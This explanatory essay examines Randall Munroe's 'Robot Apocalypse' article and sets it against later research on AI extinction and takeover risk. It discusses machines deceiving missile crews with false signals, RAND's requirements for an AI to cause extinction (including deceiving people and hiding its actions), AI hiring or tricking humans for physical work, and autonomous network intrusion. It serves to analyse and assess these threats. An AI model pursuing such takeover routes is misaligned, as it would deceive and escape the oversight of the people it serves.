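A blackout would hurt the machines, since a phone or drone that survived the pulse would still need charging. Munroe's suggestion that nuclear weapons might endanger robots more than people relies on the fact that the pulse can damage electronics but is harmless to human bodies. But people need the grid too, and his suggestion leaves out what happens to a city when the power stays off.

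Fuel pumps need electricity, trucks need fuel, and city shops typically hold only several days' food. Pry (2014), in *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Infrastructure Protection and Security Technologies*, told Congress that a pulse could kill nine in ten Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. That figure is for a national blackout lasting months or years, which EPRI's study did not support, and it seems to be based on there being very little repair or relief in that time. A shorter blackout could still kill a great many people, especially after a nuclear war.

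Over a longer period, people do have the advantage Munroe was looking for. They lived without electricity for most of history, although never eight billion at once, and they can rebuild power lines. The machines of 2012 could do neither, so if they killed the people who maintained the grid, they would eventually run out of power even without a pulse.

### The tic-tac-toe question

Munroe's closing question about tic-tac-toe refers to the film *WarGames*, whose plot closely fits his argument. It opens with an American missile officer refusing to turn his key during a drill he believes is real. So many crews fail the same test that the military gives their job to a computer. A teenager then connects to the computer, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a simulated nuclear war. The simulation appears on NORAD's screens as a real Soviet attack, which closely resembles the false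 alarm of November 1979.

The computer keeps trying to win by launching real missiles until the teenager gets it to play tic-tac-toe, and it learns that neither that game nor nuclear war has a winner. Munroe's joke is that people's survival might depend on whether the rebellious machines have learned the same lesson. The lesson applies to the machines only if they too would lose something in a nuclear war. Munroe thinks they would because of the electromagnetic pulse, but later evidence suggests that the loss of their power supply is a better reason.

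## What the argument leaves out: machine intelligence

Most of the machines in Munroe's survey cannot think about consequences, as a computer does when it gives up on nuclear war after a few games of tic-tac-toe. The article never mentions superintelligence, which is machine intelligence far better than people at nearly all mental work, including planning and persuasion. Munroe excluded machines better than today's before he began the survey, and he gave no reason to think they would be harmless. "Robot Apocalypse" is therefore not an argument against fearing superintelligence, and it would be unfair to attack it as one.

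Munroe later described the risk of swapping one question for another in TED's *Randall Munroe answers your wildest questions* (2022). He quoted the statistician John Tukey, who preferred a rough answer to the right question over an exact answer to the wrong one. Munroe said that people often rephrase a question into something they can look up, and may lose the important part when they do. He was explaining how to estimate the world's supply of paint, but the warning fits his robot article fairly well, although he did tell his readers that he was changing the question.

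### Blind machines that can lie

Munroe's machines attack blindly until the nuclear passage, where they deceive launch crews and may want to survive the war. A charitable reader could say that the machines are still stupid, and that whoever reprogrammed them did the planning and wrote the lies in advance. Software could already deceive people this way in 2012. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, had shown Iranian engineers normal readings while it wrecked their centrifuges. But the programmer would need to know the launch procedures of several countries in detail, and Munroe never mentions such a person.

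Without a human planner, the argument has to assume that the machines have the same abilities in every scenario. If they always act blindly, the nuclear danger shrinks to random false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980, which officers caught within minutes. If they can fool a missile crew, they can fool everyone else too, and the rest of the survey needs redoing. Machines that capable would be dangerous even if they couldn't walk. A phone could send its owner a convincing fake message from the police, which is much more dangerous than vibrating toward the edge of a table, and an emergency dispatcher's computer could send every ambulance to the wrong address.

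In a 2012 summary, Smithsonian Magazine considered whether phones and computers could take over remotely, but it credited Munroe with an argument he never made. The magazine wrote that this was "probably not a problem" according to "Monroe", because phones and computers have limited processing power. Munroe wrote only that phones' "options for attacking us are limited", and none of his examples involved processing power. The magazine then countered the processing-power argument by quoting the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who thinks the physical limits to computation are "not very limiting". The mistake is unfair to Munroe because a prediction that computers would stay too weak to take over would look wrong now.

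### Food, power and money

A better objection appeared within a week of the article. On August 7, 2012, Appel quoted a reader of the journalist Alex Knapp. The reader agreed with Munroe that robots could do only limited damage themselves, but argued that the best way to hurt a human is with "another human", and that machines could easily turn people against each other. Nearly all food depends on machinery for plowing and irrigation, the reader argued, so if that machinery stopped, people would have to kill each other for what was left. Cutting off gas, electricity and gasoline would start riots, and if the machines set every bank balance to zero, people could no longer trade.

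The objection is strong because it stays within Munroe's rules. The machines need no new hardware and hardly any intelligence, since most of them only have to stop working. Munroe considers machines that refuse to work, but only in his joke about factory robots.

Munroe also joked that the phones could run up huge bills, but that the computers would control the financial system anyway, which, judging from the headlines, might be "more of a liability than an asset". The joke was a good one four years after a banking crash, but it leaves out people's need for some way to pay for food.

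The reader was probably wrong to consider money the most important of the three. A government can ration food without working banks, but only if the food has been grown and delivered. Riots are also less certain than predicted. New York had widespread looting in the 1977 blackout but very little in the 2003 one. Still, people do depend on food and power, and Munroe's survey leaves this out.

### Working through people

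Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the best-known modern version of the objection in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI would not need to start with robots. It could get money online, pay or trick people into doing physical work, and later acquire its own machinery. Knapp's reader imagined machines wrecking the systems that people rely on, whereas this AI would mostly try to keep them running for its own use.

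Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI anytime soon "would be a death sentence" if the builders used something like today's methods and understood AI about as poorly as they do now.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that people already run factories, direct air traffic and perform surgery remotely, and argues that a general AI with suitable equipment could do the same. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson write that digital intelligence acts on the physical world "only through human hands", which they present as a limitation that better robots will remove. Yudkowsky and Soares see this dependence more as an opportunity for an AI, because it could hire many people to do physical work.

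An AI would also have to get into other people's computers, which Munroe's machines control from the start. AI models can now break into a hardened company network without human help, at least in a simulation with their safeguards off, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### What the machines would still need

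Intelligence does not run on nothing, though. An AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, and people currently supply all three.

RAND, an American research organization, examined this dependence in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Munroe takes much the same approach to his machines.

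They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause extinction. Humanity is so numerous and spread out that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's warheads. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases or extremely powerful greenhouse gases, but thought either would be immensely difficult to cause and could not happen by accident.

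One of the report's routes to nuclear war is the one Munroe imagined. It involves what the researchers call "hard" disinformation, which means deceiving decision-makers with manipulated technical data or signals (The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

The team judged that an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and would fail if it lacked any one of them. Munroe's machines have only some of the four.

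| What an AI would need | Munroe's machines |
|---|---|
| The aim of wiping out humanity | Have it by assumption, though they may later want to replace people instead |
| Control of key physical systems | Have it, because every computer joins the revolt |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people and hide its actions | Show it only in the nuclear passage, after an open attack has begun |
| The ability to carry on without people | Lack it |

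RAND's analysis therefore supports the hopeful side of Munroe's argument on the narrow question of extinction, but it relies on machines' need for human maintenance rather than on the electromagnetic pulse. According to a passage from the report quoted in The Sociable, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" if enough people died.

An attacker that didn't understand how much it needed its human maintainers would harm itself by attacking them, but a superintelligence presumably would not make this mistake. It could leave them alone until it had replacements, so how long people were protected would depend on how long the replacements took.

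In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of AI managing without people within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this on years of writing about self-driving cars and sidewalk delivery robots, which have always taken longer than people expected. He points out that work in the physical world needs a lot of capital and runs into practical barriers that software does not.

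Robot hands are an example of such a barrier. According to figures quoted in Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could carry 9 kilograms, and the Shadow hand, a well-known five-fingered model, could carry 4 kilograms. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms in each hand. Better software would not make either robot hand much stronger.

However, a superintelligence could try to design a better hand, and Lee's estimate is based on the track record of human engineers. Nobody knows how much faster a superintelligence would work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody tries to estimate how long such an AI would need to develop a given technology, or what resources it would use. That is a pity, because these estimates sound like the kind of rough calculation that Munroe does well.

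Some of the same RAND researchers have since considered what happens as robots become more capable. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or a human enemy who uses one, which is very close to Munroe's assumption. In their main example, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, putting a million people at direct risk and disrupting a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs might be slow because robots could have replaced the people who knew how to do them.

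Their advice includes designing robots for specialized work and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. This would deliberately preserve some of the handicaps Munroe describes. For example, a warehouse robot that cannot climb stairs would still be confined to one floor if someone hacked it.

### Losing control without dying out

Extinction is a fair test of Munroe's article, because Lombino asked how long humanity would last. But people could survive and still lose control of their future. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argues that RAND used the wrong threshold, since conquerors seldom kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed the center of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, and a country of nine million surrendered. That is about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. A million attack drones that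 each killed one person would kill almost the same proportion of the world's population. By the Observatory's reasoning, humanity might surrender after losses it could easily survive.

The comparison leaves out that Germany had an army inside the Netherlands to enforce the surrender, and that the Dutch government continued the war from London. Munroe's machines could not occupy a country or even offer terms, because they strike blindly and could not stop when people gave in. Conquest by forced surrender takes an enemy that can make threats and keep bargains, so the objection is strong only if the machines are intelligent, a case Munroe left out.

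The Observatory adds that an AI might weaken resistance beforehand by manipulating the media, or take money from banks and hire people. It admits that this is speculative. One reader replied that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the essay should have named a method of extinction that RAND had missed. The Observatory answered that an AI in control would have billions of years to find one. That is a reasonable answer about time, but the Observatory assumes that the AI gets control.

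Control might also pass to machines without any attack. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes people letting AI shape more and more of their choices because it is convenient. He warns that there may be no "clear, dramatic moment" when they lose the ability to decide for themselves. He and the mathematician Alvin Moon have modeled how this could happen, though a model cannot show that it will. People would then willingly keep supplying the electricity and repairs that machines need, so the machines' dependence on them would not prevent the loss of control.

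### Munroe's comics about robots and AI

Munroe does not appear to have discussed AI risk directly in any interview. The host of his 2022 TED interview mentioned the AI revolution as a typical subject for the show, but they talked about geysers, vacuum-tube phones, and whether the world's bananas would fit in its churches. Munroe's comics, though written as jokes, are a better guide to his views.

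Munroe drew the xkcd comic *More Accurate* in 2009, three years before the article. It begins like *The Terminator*, with a man bursting in to protect a woman named Sarah from a robot assassin. He is still promising to fight for her when an explosion kills them both, and the last panel shows a drone overhead. The comic's hover text refers to "actual fleets of robot assassins patrolling the skies".

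The drone is deadlier than the film's android but much less intelligent. The Terminator looks Sarah up in a phone book and searches for her in person, as explain xkcd's *More Accurate* points out, while the drones of the time relied on people to choose their targets.

xkcd's *Judgment Day*, from early 2016, takes a kinder view of intelligent machines. The title is the *Terminator* films' name for the day the machines start a nuclear war. In Munroe's version, by explain xkcd's *Robot Future* account, AI that has become sentient uses its power to prevent war. The hover text is about the many booster rockets the job took, which Amazon had luckily just built for same-day delivery to the Moon. Four years earlier, Munroe had imagined computers tricking people into firing nuclear weapons, so he evidently did not think that a machine takeover could go only one way.

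Munroe's two robot comics of 2018 are more direct. In xkcd's *Robots*, he responds to the video of Boston Dynamics robots opening a door. A man watching the video announces that everyone is going to die. His friend says that people see a robot open a door and instantly assume they are in mortal danger, so it would make more sense to say that the robots are going to die. In the hover text, Munroe tells readers to be nervous instead about "the people with the resources to build them".

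A month later, xkcd's *Robot Future* (2018) put the same worry on a timeline. AI first becomes advanced enough to control unstoppable swarms of killer robots, and later becomes self-aware and rebels. Munroe labels the stretch after the rebellion the part that lots of people seem to worry about, and the stretch before it "the part I'm worried about". In the hover text he adds, "I worry about who the machines give power to."

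This position is more serious than anything in "Robot Apocalypse", and it fits the history of drones, which have so far killed people on other people's orders. The timeline still allows for a rebellion but puts the danger from human owners first. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably object that the owners may lose control much earlier than Munroe's timeline suggests, since an AI could work against people without being self-aware.
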